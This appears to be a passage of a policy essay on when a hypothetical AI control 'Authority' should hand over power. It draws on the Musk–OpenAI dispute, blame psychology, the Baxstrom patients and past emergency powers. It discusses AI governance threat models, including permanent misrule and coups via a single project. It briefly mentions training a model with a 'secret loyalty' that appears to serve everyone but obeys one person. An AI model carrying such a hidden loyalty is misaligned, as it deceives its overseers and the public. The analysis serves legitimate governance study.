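OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk were suspicious of Google from the start. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's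 concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars and should raise the money through a for-profit company. Musk, the biggest backer, wanted to run it. He set out his terms that September in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and his co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would hold three other seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 people, or more likely 16, at which point he would have 25% of the votes.

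The email gave no date for this. It also said that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk's four appointees could therefore have preserved his majority by blocking new members. The other founders could have blocked new members too, and Musk may have meant the rule as protection for everyone. He added that if everyone else they invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

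Brockman and Sutskever replied on September 20. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, could create one. But they said Musk's terms would let him become a dictator too, if he chose. They feared that as the company approached AGI, he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". As evidence, they pointed out that during the negotiation he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job.

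Musk had told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their ability to leave OpenAI was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. The Authority's staff would have the same problem, since a threat to resign means little when the models are already running.

Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman as well. They asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation, and said they did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the issue of control earlier. Musk replied to their email nine minutes later, calling it "the final straw" and saying he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. He left the board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

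OpenAI published these emails during a legal fight with Musk and chose which ones to include. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), the company itself accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal.

The dispute reached a federal court in Oakland in April 2026, where Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He said the control he had asked for was reasonable and temporary. "If I'm providing almost all the money here", he testified, "it seems like initial control would make sense" (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*). He compared it to his stake in Tesla, which he said had fallen from a majority to around 15% (Newsday, 2026), but he still runs Tesla despite the smaller stake. He also said that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement and really wanted as much of the company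 as possible for themselves (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026).

Altman told the jury that Musk had at first asked for 90% of the equity and later for less, but always for a majority, according to DW. He testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not commit to that in a contract (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). When the co-founders asked what would happen if Musk died while in control, he supposedly suggested passing control to his children. According to Quartz, Altman thought Musk wanted to keep control for the long term, partly because he was unwilling to trust other people with important decisions. Altman was accusing Musk of what this report calls an indispensability belief.

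Before one meeting about control, Musk gave Brockman and Sutskever new Teslas, and even this gift raised suspicion. Brockman told the court that it felt like Musk was "buttering us up", according to *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'*. Inesi and colleagues studied similar cynicism about favors, but in people with more power than the giver. Here Musk had more power than the people who doubted his motives. They may have been right, since he wanted their agreement at the time.

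The verdict settled little of this. The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* noted. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on May 18 the nine-person advisory jury found after about two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal.

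The co-founders' best argument was that Musk's terms made everything depend on his future choices. That objection didn't depend on whether he would have given up control, which nobody can know. Altman made a similar point in court when he said that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). A holder who takes that seriously must apply it to itself as well as to its rivals, which raises *k* along with *g*.

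Suspicion inside OpenAI continued after Musk was kept out. Sutskever testified that he later spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later after employees protested. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and told the court that he believed he was trustworthy.

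In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman wrote a post about why AI companies quarrel so bitterly. He thought the field had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He was comparing Tolkien's Ring to the struggle over who controls AGI, not to AGI itself. He also wrote that he was proud of resisting Musk's push for one-sided control, according to The Decoder. Musk had earlier claimed that the Ring had corrupted Altman. An interviewer at a TED event put this claim to Altman and noted that it might equally apply to Musk, as *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety* recounts.

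### When a rival really is dangerous

Some of the people who want to take over from the Authority may be as bad as the directors fear. Someone who wanted to dominate others would have good reason to talk about openness and democracy until the handover was complete. Trusting every candidate would be reckless, so the directors need a way to tell when their suspicions are justified.

A piece of evidence should count against a candidate only to the extent that it is more likely if the candidate means harm than if it doesn't. The table starts from a 10% chance that a laboratory means harm. The percentages are invented, and each row shows the effect of one piece of evidence on its own.

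| What the directors learn | Chance of this if the laboratory means harm | Chance if it means well | Updated chance that it means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It criticizes the Authority in public | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| It hides chips after losing its access | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| It refuses inspections that other candidates accept | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| It tries to steal a model's weights | 20% | 1% | 69% |

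An attempted theft brings the chance that a laboratory is ill-intentioned near 25%. Most ill-intentioned laboratories would never try one, but well-intentioned laboratories hardly ever would either, so an attempt is still strong evidence. Public criticism and hidden chips may upset the directors more, but neither raises the chance nearly as far. If the theft really happened, the directors would be right to refuse that laboratory as a successor, and to extend the mandate if no other successor was ready.

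The evidence in the OpenAI case varies in strength. The 2017 emails show that Musk wanted control at the start, but people who later step aside are about as likely to want that as people who don't. His alleged refusal to sign a contract promising to give up control would be stronger evidence, because someone who expects to give it up loses little by promising to in writing. But that claim comes from Altman, his opponent in court, and a founder might also refuse because he couldn't predict when investors would arrive. Sutskever's complaint about Altman concerned particular conduct over a long period, and former board members also testified that they had removed Altman because of concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Other people can check complaints about particular conduct, though these came from people in conflict with him.

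The directors could also test a suspicion by restoring some of the laboratory's access under supervision and seeing whether it declared its remaining chips. A laboratory that had hidden them out of fear would probably be relieved to declare them, and if it kept hiding them, it could no longer easily use fear as an excuse. The directors would have to start with models that could do little damage if misused, because a patient enemy would behave well until it got more powerful ones.

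Early in the year, while their own position is secure, directors should write down what they think of each candidate and what would change their minds. If their opinion of a laboratory falls sharply in the last month, they can check whether they have learned anything new about it. They should also notice if they end up suspecting everyone. If each of three unrelated candidates has a 10% chance of being ill-intentioned, the chance that all three are is only 0.1%. Directors who distrust all three, but can't point to a specific act by each, have more reason to doubt their own judgment than to stay another year.

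## Why the risks of handover are seen and the costs of control are not

Directors who judge every rival fairly can still get the handover comparison wrong. If they vote to hand over control and a laboratory's model then kills thousands of people, everyone will hear about the deaths and the vote. If they keep control, most of the harm is counted in *c*, the ordinary cost of a year of control, and *k*, the yearly chance that control becomes permanent misrule. Neither a medicine that arrives four years late nor a small rise in the chance of a dictatorship makes the news.

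The directors get constant reminders of the risks of handing over control but hardly any of what is lost by keeping it. This is partly because of how people assign blame, partly because nobody can observe what the world would be like without the Authority, and partly because the directors decide one year at a time.

### Who gets the blame

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, studied how people blame a government that fails to stop a terrorist attack. They asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Just over half said it should balance how likely each attack is against how bad it would be, and almost nobody said it should try to avoid blame. But likelihood had little to do with how much another 111 students blamed the government after an attack. They blamed it more for an attack with a hijacked airplane (3.50 on a scale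 from 0 to 6) than for one with a truck bomb (2.90), although they thought the truck bomb was more likely.

Experts did much the same when McGraw and colleagues surveyed members of a society for decision analysts, who recommend weighing outcomes by their probability. Each member rated 14 possible attacks for either blame or likelihood, then said how high a budget priority each attack should be. Their priorities had an average correlation of 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood.

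In the final experiment, some participants saw a ranking of how likely the attacks were. They gave more of the budget to the more likely attacks, but the ranking had no effect on blame. Each group had only about 18 people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, the Authority's directors could publish an honest estimate that a handover carries a 0.5% yearly risk, and it would not protect them from blame if the disaster happened.

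There is stronger evidence that people judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) had 692 people rate medical decisions. People rated the same decision much higher when it ended well, by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even those who said outcomes shouldn't count rated it 0.64 standard deviations higher.

People also tend to condemn someone more for causing harm than for letting it happen, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a 1991 experiment with 313 people. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Across the stories, participants rated harmful action as more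 immoral than harmful inaction by a little under half a standard deviation.

The bias persisted here, although critics had doubted that it extends much beyond decisions about vaccines, or that it would persist if each person saw only one version of a story. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, which combines 21 samples, puts the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. There were some signs that journals had favored positive results, and the effect was weaker for people's decisions than for their judgments of blame.

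It is unclear which choice counts as the omission for the Authority. Formally, extending the mandate is the action, because it lapses unless the directors vote to extend it. But a handover gives models and passwords to new people, and any harm would come through them, whereas an extension leaves everything where it was. Most onlookers would probably see the handover as the action. The effect may also be larger or smaller for directors than for a tennis player, because preventing harm is the directors' job.

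Officials expect to be blamed and act to avoid it. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a public administration about *defensive decisions*, in which a manager knows which option is best for the organization but picks another for self-protection. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been defensive.

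The costs of such decisions seldom appear in any accounts. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) made a first estimate for one large organization, putting its missed opportunities at 10.8% of its annual revenue.

Fear of blame directs the Authority's attention to smaller disasters rather than the worst outcomes. Nobody would be left to blame the directors after human extinction, or free to blame them under permanent misrule. But an AI-designed virus that killed ten thousand people before doctors contained it would ruin their reputations. Directors who want above all to avoid blame for such a virus may accept a higher chance of permanent misrule to do so. They would still have good reason to guard their own models, because everyone would know that stolen weights had come from their data center.

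### What ten quiet years can show

The Authority's clean record is weak evidence that it handles its own models well, but a short calculation shows that the record is no evidence that the world needs the Authority.

Suppose that under control the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year. The directors start by considering two possibilities equally likely. Either control is needed, and without it the chance would be 5% a year, or control isn't needed, and the chance would still be 0.5%. Then ten years pass without a catastrophe.

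The chance of ten quiet years under control is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. It is 95% whether or not control is needed, because in both cases the yearly chance under control is 0.5%. By Bayes' rule, the updated chance that control is needed is

**(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.5**

The Authority's excellent record gives the directors no reason to change their estimates. Two directors who began at 80% and 20% would still hold those estimates after arguing about the record for a decade.

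People can learn whether control is needed only by observing what happens with less of it. The table compares three kinds of evidence, assuming in each case a 50% chance that control is needed before the evidence is considered. The figures in the last row are invented.

| What the directors observe | Chance of this if control is needed | Chance if it isn't | Updated chance that control is needed |
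|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years under control | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Ten quiet years without control | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| One trial year in which outsiders train somewhat stronger models, with no near miss | 15% | 80% | 16% |

Even ten quiet years without control would be fairly weak evidence, since a 5% danger often fails to show up in a decade. Nobody should run that experiment anyway. A limited trial is safer and more informative, provided the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe but strong enough to cause near misses. If the trial year produced a near miss, the chance that control is needed would rise to 81%, and the directors would have a much better argument for extending control than their own clean record.

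Without a trial, directors can easily treat whatever happens as support for control. They conclude from a quiet year that control is working, and from a narrow escape that the danger is real. But if a narrow escape makes control look more necessary, a year without one must make it look at least slightly less necessary.

### The patients New York thought were too dangerous to move

In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court forced New York State into an experiment of this kind with mental patients. Police in Rochester had arrested Johnnie Baxstrom for assault in 1958, and he went to prison for a term of up to three years. In 1961 the state moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital that the prison service ran for mentally ill convicts. When his sentence ended that December, the hospital kept him because state psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. Baxstrom wrote his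 own petition for release. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by holding him without the jury trial that other patients could have, and without a proper review of whether he was dangerous.

The state then had to move 967 patients from Dannemora and another secure hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them. Henry Steadman, who worked for the state's mental health department, and colleagues including Joseph Cocozza studied what happened to the patients. Steadman reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that by 1970 only 26 of the 967, or 2.7%, had gone back to a secure hospital. In a sample of 246 patients, 20% had some record of assault over the four years. The 121 people in the sample who left hospital altogether for a time spent an average of more than two years in the community.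 During that time, police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine. Only three of the convictions were for felonies.

The psychiatrists' judgments were better than chance. Steadman compared the patients they had held back with 359 others whom psychiatrists had chosen to transfer in the two years before the ruling. Only 6% of the chosen group had a recorded assault, so the patients held back were more dangerous, although they were also about ten years younger. But the psychiatrists overestimated the danger, since four out of five of the patients they held back had no recorded assault.

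Better selection would have helped only to a limited extent. The most useful rule the researchers later found picked out patients under 50 with a more serious criminal record. Of 98 released patients, 36 fitted that description. Eleven of the 36 later did something violent, as did three of the other 62. Keeping all 36 locked up would have stopped 11 of the 14 violent patients, but would also have detained 25 people who did nothing violent.

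Before 1966, the hospitals could not have discovered their mistake. A harmless patient who stayed at Dannemora never got the chance to live peacefully somewhere else, so nothing in the records showed that he could have. The people who assessed patients also had personal reasons to be cautious. *Risky Business* (2011) describes the bad publicity and lawsuits that can follow when someone judged safe turns violent. One hospital fired administrators after a patient escaped, even though he hurt nobody. Wrongly detaining someone rarely has such consequences for the assessor, and a court shares the responsibility. Little research has measured these pressures directly, so it's hard to know how much of the error they explain.

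The Baxstrom case differs from the Authority's in several ways. The patients were middle-aged, and the state had held them for an average of 14 years. Steadman expected younger patients to behave differently, and denied that his findings meant New York should close its secure hospitals. The transfer was also closer to a staged handover than to an immediate release, since half of the patients were still in civil hospitals four and a half years later. Most importantly, New York could survive its mistakes, but if 2.7% of handovers ended in an existential catastrophe, that would be far too many.

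So the case gives no estimate of *g*, the yearly chance of a catastrophe after a handover, but it does show that qualified people can greatly overestimate a danger for years when they never see what happens to anyone they release. It also suggests a remedy. By 2008, according to *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, psychiatrists no longer accepted the view that nobody in their field could predict violence, because several methods now did so consistently. Such methods depend on records of what people did after they left, which a hospital can't collect if it lets nobody leave.

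### Dangerous drugs and late ones

Drug regulators can make the same two mistakes, approving a drug that does harm or delaying one that works. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary by a longtime critic of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that the agency has an incentive to delay. Newspapers can name some of the people a bad drug killed, but those who died waiting for a good drug, whom the commentary describes as an "invisible graveyard", are hard to identify.

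The same standard for approving drugs can be far too strict for some patients and too lax for others. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the best figure for different diseases by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, using data on how much illness and early death each disease causes in America. For pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no effective treatment, the best figure was 27.9%, more than ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%.

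The Authority could reason like this about models that are too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. If such a model would help doctors find treatments for a common fatal disease, the directors could compare how many people would die in accidents with how many would die waiting, and accept a higher risk than they would for a model that writes advertisements. The method is less useful for the strongest models, where *k* matters far more than *c*.

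### What a single AI project would cost

The best account of what goes into *c* and *k* for AI is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note about merging all Western AGI development into one project. Forethought expects four main costs, none of which would be easy to see from outside.

People would have less access to advanced AI under a single project. Competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and a single project would lack that reason. Forethought has in mind future AI that might let people improve their own lives more than has ever been possible, so anyone without it would lose influence as well as convenience. But people wouldn't miss these products, because they would never have used them.

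Keeping emergency control would also make the world less pluralistic. If few groups have powerful AI, few can use it to try out their own ideas about how to live, and humanity is less likely to explore many kinds of future before settling on one. This loss may be the hardest to notice, because people can't complain about losing ways of life that haven't been invented yet.

Outside checks would get weaker. Rival developers have the expertise to spot malpractice and a commercial motive to expose it. They also have to convince customers that their models serve the customer and not just the developer. The Authority's directors could promise to be just as open, but they could later change that policy. They would have less reason to keep the promise than a company would, because their customers could not leave for a competitor.

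Finally, a single national project would raise the risk of a coup. A few people would have the strongest models to themselves, with no competitor close behind and no commercial pressure to release them. Someone inside could train a model to have a *secret loyalty*, so that it appeared to serve everyone but really obeyed one person, and fewer independent experts could detect it. The government and the developers would also become more closely connected, and the president would give one project more attention than any one of five.

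Limited access and lost pluralism mostly add to *c*, and the risk of a coup adds to *k*. Weaker checks also add to *k*. They add to *h*, the danger under the Authority's own control, because outsiders would catch fewer of its technical mistakes.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it considers the question very unclear. Merging projects would reduce racing among Western developers. One well-defended project might also be harder to steal from, though thieves would try harder. Forethought's judgment depends partly on its estimate that the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Barnett and Scher, who expect loss of control by default, could accept all of these harms and still want a single authority.

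The note also assumes a Western project in a race with China. If the major powers created the Authority together, it would have the advantage of not provoking that race, but it would have no foreign rival to keep it in check.

One of Forethought's suggestions would make the costs of control easier to see. A central project would do only the basic training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers would then have some idea of what the strongest AI could do for them, and would complain if the Authority held it back for no good reason.

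### How a small cost grows

The last part of the asymmetry comes from deciding one year at a time. In the earlier invented example, a cost of 0.05 is small next to the 0.30 that another year of control avoids. But *c* may rise as the Authority's models improve, because the gap widens between what AI could do for people and what the public is allowed to use.

Suppose *k* is 0.1%, which adds 0.10 to the loss from each year of control, and *c* starts at 0.05 and grows by a fifth every year, with everything else unchanged.

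| Year of control | Ordinary cost that year (*c*) | Loss avoided | Loss brought | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Extend |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Extend |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Extend |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.31 | Hand over |
| 15 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.74 | Hand over |

The right answer changes between the eighth year and the ninth, when *c* rises by less than 0.04 and nothing happens that would prompt a meeting. Directors who only ask whether things have got much worse since the last vote will answer no every time. If they keep using the first year's figure, they will still put the loss from control at 0.15 in the fifteenth year, when the actual loss is more than twice the loss that control prevents.

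*c* could fall rather than grow if the Authority used its models to develop medicines and gave them to everyone. But *k* can also rise gradually, especially if secrecy leaves fewer outsiders each year who would recognize a problem. The directors would need to re-estimate both before every vote, which is difficult when the best evidence about *c* would come from products that nobody has been allowed to make.

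### When people let go too soon

All this suggests that holders will keep control too long, but people sometimes abandon precautions too early. In *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, Kunreuther (2009) warned that people become complacent about events that have not happened again, and that many assume another attack won't affect them. McGraw and colleagues cite a study in which people, after a year without incident, remembered having predicted less terrorism than they had. After ten quiet years, the public may therefore conclude that the danger was never serious. That conclusion is as unjustified as the directors' belief that control must be working, because quiet years are equally likely whether the danger was never serious or control prevented a catastrophe.

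During the influenza pandemic, in the autumn of 1918, San Francisco ordered people to wear masks in public. The city lifted the order on November 21, after about a month, when the epidemic seemed to be ending. Cases rose again, and the city brought the order back in January 1919 despite organized opposition. It's uncertain how much gauze masks helped, but officials who believed in them lifted the order before the epidemic was over.

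Everyone in San Francisco felt the burden of the mask order, and they could complain to officials who depended on their votes. The patients at Dannemora bore a far heavier burden, but few other people saw it, and the patients had almost no influence over the decision. A precaution is likely to end too soon when many people feel its burden and can make the decision-makers listen. If it instead withholds benefits that nobody has had yet, and the decision-makers would be blamed for ending it, it is likely to last too long.

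The Authority could start out like San Francisco and end up like Dannemora. In its first year, developers have just lost contracts, investors have lost money, and customers remember the products they were about to get. They can all name what they lost because of control, and some can afford lobbyists. If directors or governments give in to them, control might end just as the most dangerous models arrive. A warning about hidden costs is least needed in this early period, when an extension is most likely to be right.

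By the tenth year those developers have closed or work for the Authority. Younger people have only ever used the weaker models. Public fear of AI has probably faded too, but that shortens the Authority's control only if the public can end it. If the directors alone decide, the public may stop paying attention to the Authority, which makes misrule easier. A new accident would revive the fear and strengthen the case for keeping control, even if it had nothing to do with how many groups were training models.

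The directors can get some idea of which mistake they are closer to making by looking at who objects. If the loudest calls for a handover come from companies with billions to gain, the directors should check whether those companies have new evidence about safety. If hardly anyone objects in the tenth year, the directors can't conclude that little is being lost under control, because the people who would have gained most from a handover may not know what they are missing.

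## How past emergency powers were prolonged and what ended them

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to extend emergency control of AI, but governments have extended other emergency powers many times. Their records show what leaders said at each renewal, who had to agree, and sometimes what happened after the powers ended. The table covers five well-known cases. Most of the emergencies people remember are ones that lasted, so these cases can help explain how emergencies are prolonged, but they can't show how often that happens.

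| Case | Danger cited | Length | Who judged that it remained | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martial law in Taiwan | Communist invasion and subversion | 38 years | The ruling party | Reform under pressure |
| US emergency over Iran | Seizure of the US embassy, later poor relations | 47 years so far | The president | Still in force |
| State of exception in El Salvador | Gang killings | Over 4½ years so far | A legislature loyal to the president | Still in force |
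| State of emergency in France | Terrorism | Just under 2 years | Government and parliament | A new law that kept some of the powers |
| US atomic secrecy and presidential control | Nuclear weapons in enemy hands | About 80 years so far | Nobody has to | Still in force |

### Taiwan ended martial law while the danger remained

In 1949 the Chinese Nationalists lost a civil war to the Communists and fled to Taiwan with about two million supporters, as the Los Angeles Times' *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight* recounts. They kept the island under martial law for 38 years, during which military courts could try civilians and nobody could form a new political party. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The End of Martial Law* (2017), a security agency called the Garrison Command detained, tortured and murdered dissidents.

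Taiwan faced a real threat from China, which shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s and never gave up its claim to the rest. Officials could have cited this threat at any time to justify another year of martial law. Yet in October 1986 the ruling party's Central Standing Committee voted unanimously to lift it. *Symbol of Confidence* (1986), published in the government magazine Taiwan Review, acknowledged that the threat of unification by force remained and attributed the change to the country's new confidence in itself.

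When martial law ended in July 1987, the government's spokesman said that the Communist threat "has not diminished", according to Taiwan Review's *Emergency Decree Lifted* (1987). He also quoted the premier, who said the decision meant only that the government and people could now manage a crisis "in a democratic manner". In the handover comparison, these officials were claiming that ordinary institutions had become good enough to lower *g*, the danger after a handover, even though the threat remained.

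The same officials also show how people who hold emergency powers can misjudge the harm those powers do. The spokesman said that the emergency's effect on citizens had been "minimal" and that some still did not know about it, though the people held in military prisons did. The authorities freed 58 political prisoners in 1987, according to the U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1987*.

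There are also signs of a belief that the ruling party was indispensable. *Symbol of Confidence* credited the reform to years of "gradual political tutelage" by the party. But the party had banned people from forming their own parties, which is how they would have learned politics. It also treated some of them as enemies. After a rally in Kaohsiung in 1979, a military court convicted opposition leaders of sedition.

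People disagree about why the party gave up its emergency powers. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Reform in Taiwan*, a common explanation at the time was that President Chiang Ching-kuo wanted to leave a good legacy, although he had to overcome hardliners to make the change. He had already said in 1985 that no member of his family would run to succeed him (Taipei Times, *JAN. 8 to Jan. 14*, 2018). China Change's *Chiang Chang-kuo and the Democratization of Taiwan* (2013) gives more credit to a democratic movement that had been pressing the party since the 1970s.

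The events of 1986 support both the view that pressure ended martial law in Taiwan and the view that Chiang chose to end it. In May, over a thousand police officers surrounded a rally against martial law. In August, the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee visited Taiwan and openly suggested lifting it. In September, activists founded an illegal opposition party, and Chiang did not have them arrested. In the Heritage Foundation's *Democracy in China, Part 2*, one of Chiang's aides recalled that on October 7 Chiang told the publisher of The Washington Post that martial law would soon end. If pressure was the main cause, Taiwan is weak evidence that a leader who holds emergency powers will give them up without it.

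The government gave up control in stages. A new security law kept some of the old restrictions, and a few opposition members called the new measures almost as oppressive as martial law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The government stayed formally mobilized against the Communists until 1991, and kept martial law until late 1992 on Kinmen and Matsu, the islands closest to the Chinese coast. It was sensible to give up control first where the danger was smaller.

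No disaster followed the end of martial law in Taiwan. People held more than 1,700 street demonstrations in the first year, by the official count, while the economy boomed and reform continued after Chiang's death, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. But ending martial law did not give China any new weapons, and the government could have reimposed it within hours if China had launched an invasion fleet. An Authority that gave its strongest models to a dozen developers would be spreading the dangerous technology itself, and might not be able to take it back.

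### American emergencies that presidents renew every year

In 1976 a US Senate committee was dismayed to find four national emergencies still in force, one of them from 1933. Congress then passed the National Emergencies Act, which made emergencies expire after a year unless the president renewed them. The Act also let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority vote. *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* (Healy, 2024) explains how that safeguard failed. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn a president's action without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Since then, Congress has needed two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. By May 2024, 43 national emergencies were in force.

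The person who has the power therefore decides whether it is still needed, much as the Authority's directors do. Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) was urging Congress to start limiting these powers as recently as November 2026.

The emergency over Iran is the oldest and longest-running declared under the Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President Carter declared it in November 1979 after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. President Trump did so again on November 3, 2026. He justified the renewal in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) by saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981.

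Trump could have given much better reasons, but his notice didn't mention the conflict with Iran. Two weeks later his intelligence director told Congress that Iranian threats to Americans had "substantially increased", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Threats from Iran Have Increased Substantially, US Intelligence Director Says* (2026). PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade, enduring electricity cuts* (2026) reported that by the end of the month Iranians were enduring power cuts under an American military blockade. The reasons Trump gave would have applied equally well in a quiet year, so a reader can't tell from such a renewal whether anyone has looked at the danger.

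Part of the explanation is legal. Most later sanctions on Iran rest on a separate emergency from 1995, so the older one does little except keep existing arrangements in place. A holder can extend its powers for a routine reason like this without any of the four distortions. A holder's belief that it is indispensable also can't explain 47 years of renewals by presidents of both parties, several of whom thought their predecessors unfit for the job.

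Hidden costs are a better explanation for why these emergencies last, because the people who lose from them are mostly foreigners who cannot vote. Americans sometimes lose too. Healy describes the case of Garad Jama, a US citizen who ran a money-transfer business for Somali immigrants in Minneapolis. In November 2001 the government froze his accounts under an emergency declared after the September 11 attacks, and he could not pay his rent or buy groceries. It took nine months and a lawsuit before the government removed him from its sanctions list for lack of evidence. The broader emergency that President Bush declared three days after the attacks is also still in force. Trump renewed it in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

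The Iran emergency is also an extreme case. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 emergencies declared up to June 2026. By then, presidents had ended 32, five had expired without renewal, and Congress had ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in 2023. In at least six of those endings, a new emergency replaced the old one.

Looking only at emergencies still in force can make emergencies seem to last longer than they usually do. Presidents declared 29 emergencies between 1979 and 2000, and the median one lasted between six and seven years. By June 2026, 23 had ended, and the remaining six were all at least 28 years old.

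Selection doesn't explain everything, because long emergencies have also become normal. Twelve of the 17 emergencies that presidents declared between 2001 and 2010 lasted at least 15 years, compared with nine of the 29 earlier ones. Perhaps this is because a president can renew an emergency with a page of text but is likely to be questioned for ending it.

A president can also bring an emergency back with a signature, so the risk of ending one too soon is small. An emergency over the security of the power grid, declared in 2020, seems to have run out without anyone formally ending it, and Trump declared another in August 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Authority's directors could not rely on being able to restart so easily.

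### El Salvador and the problem of success

El Salvador's legislature approved a state of exception on March 27, 2022, after a surge of gang violence killed more than 80 people. It suspended several rights, including the right to be told the reason for one's arrest. The constitution allows such a suspension for 30 days, and it can be extended 30 days at a time by new decree if the circumstances that caused it continue. The latest extension is the 57th and runs until December 27, 2026, according to *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026), in the San Salvador newspaper Diario Co Latino.

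Legislators first imposed the state of exception because gangs were killing people, but the reason for renewing it has changed. When they passed the 56th extension, with 57 votes in a chamber of 60, the stated purpose was to preserve the security gains, according to News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026). Legislators can therefore justify another extension whether killings rise or fall.

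The gains are large, however. According to official figures in News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026), El Salvador had 1,326 days without a homicide between June 2019, when President Nayib Bukele took office, and late September 2026. Of these, 1,212 came after the state of exception began. The share of days without a homicide rose from about 11% before the measure to 74% since. Many Salvadorans who could not safely cross a gang boundary in 2021 can now walk where they like, so their support for the measure is understandable.

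The legislators overstate their case when they compare the present with 2015, when the murder rate was 106.3 per 100,000 people. The rate had already fallen to about 18 by 2021, before the state of exception. The change in homicide-free days also doesn't show that the measure is still needed, because most of the effect may have come from the mass arrests of the first year. Testing whether it is still needed would require relaxing it somewhere.

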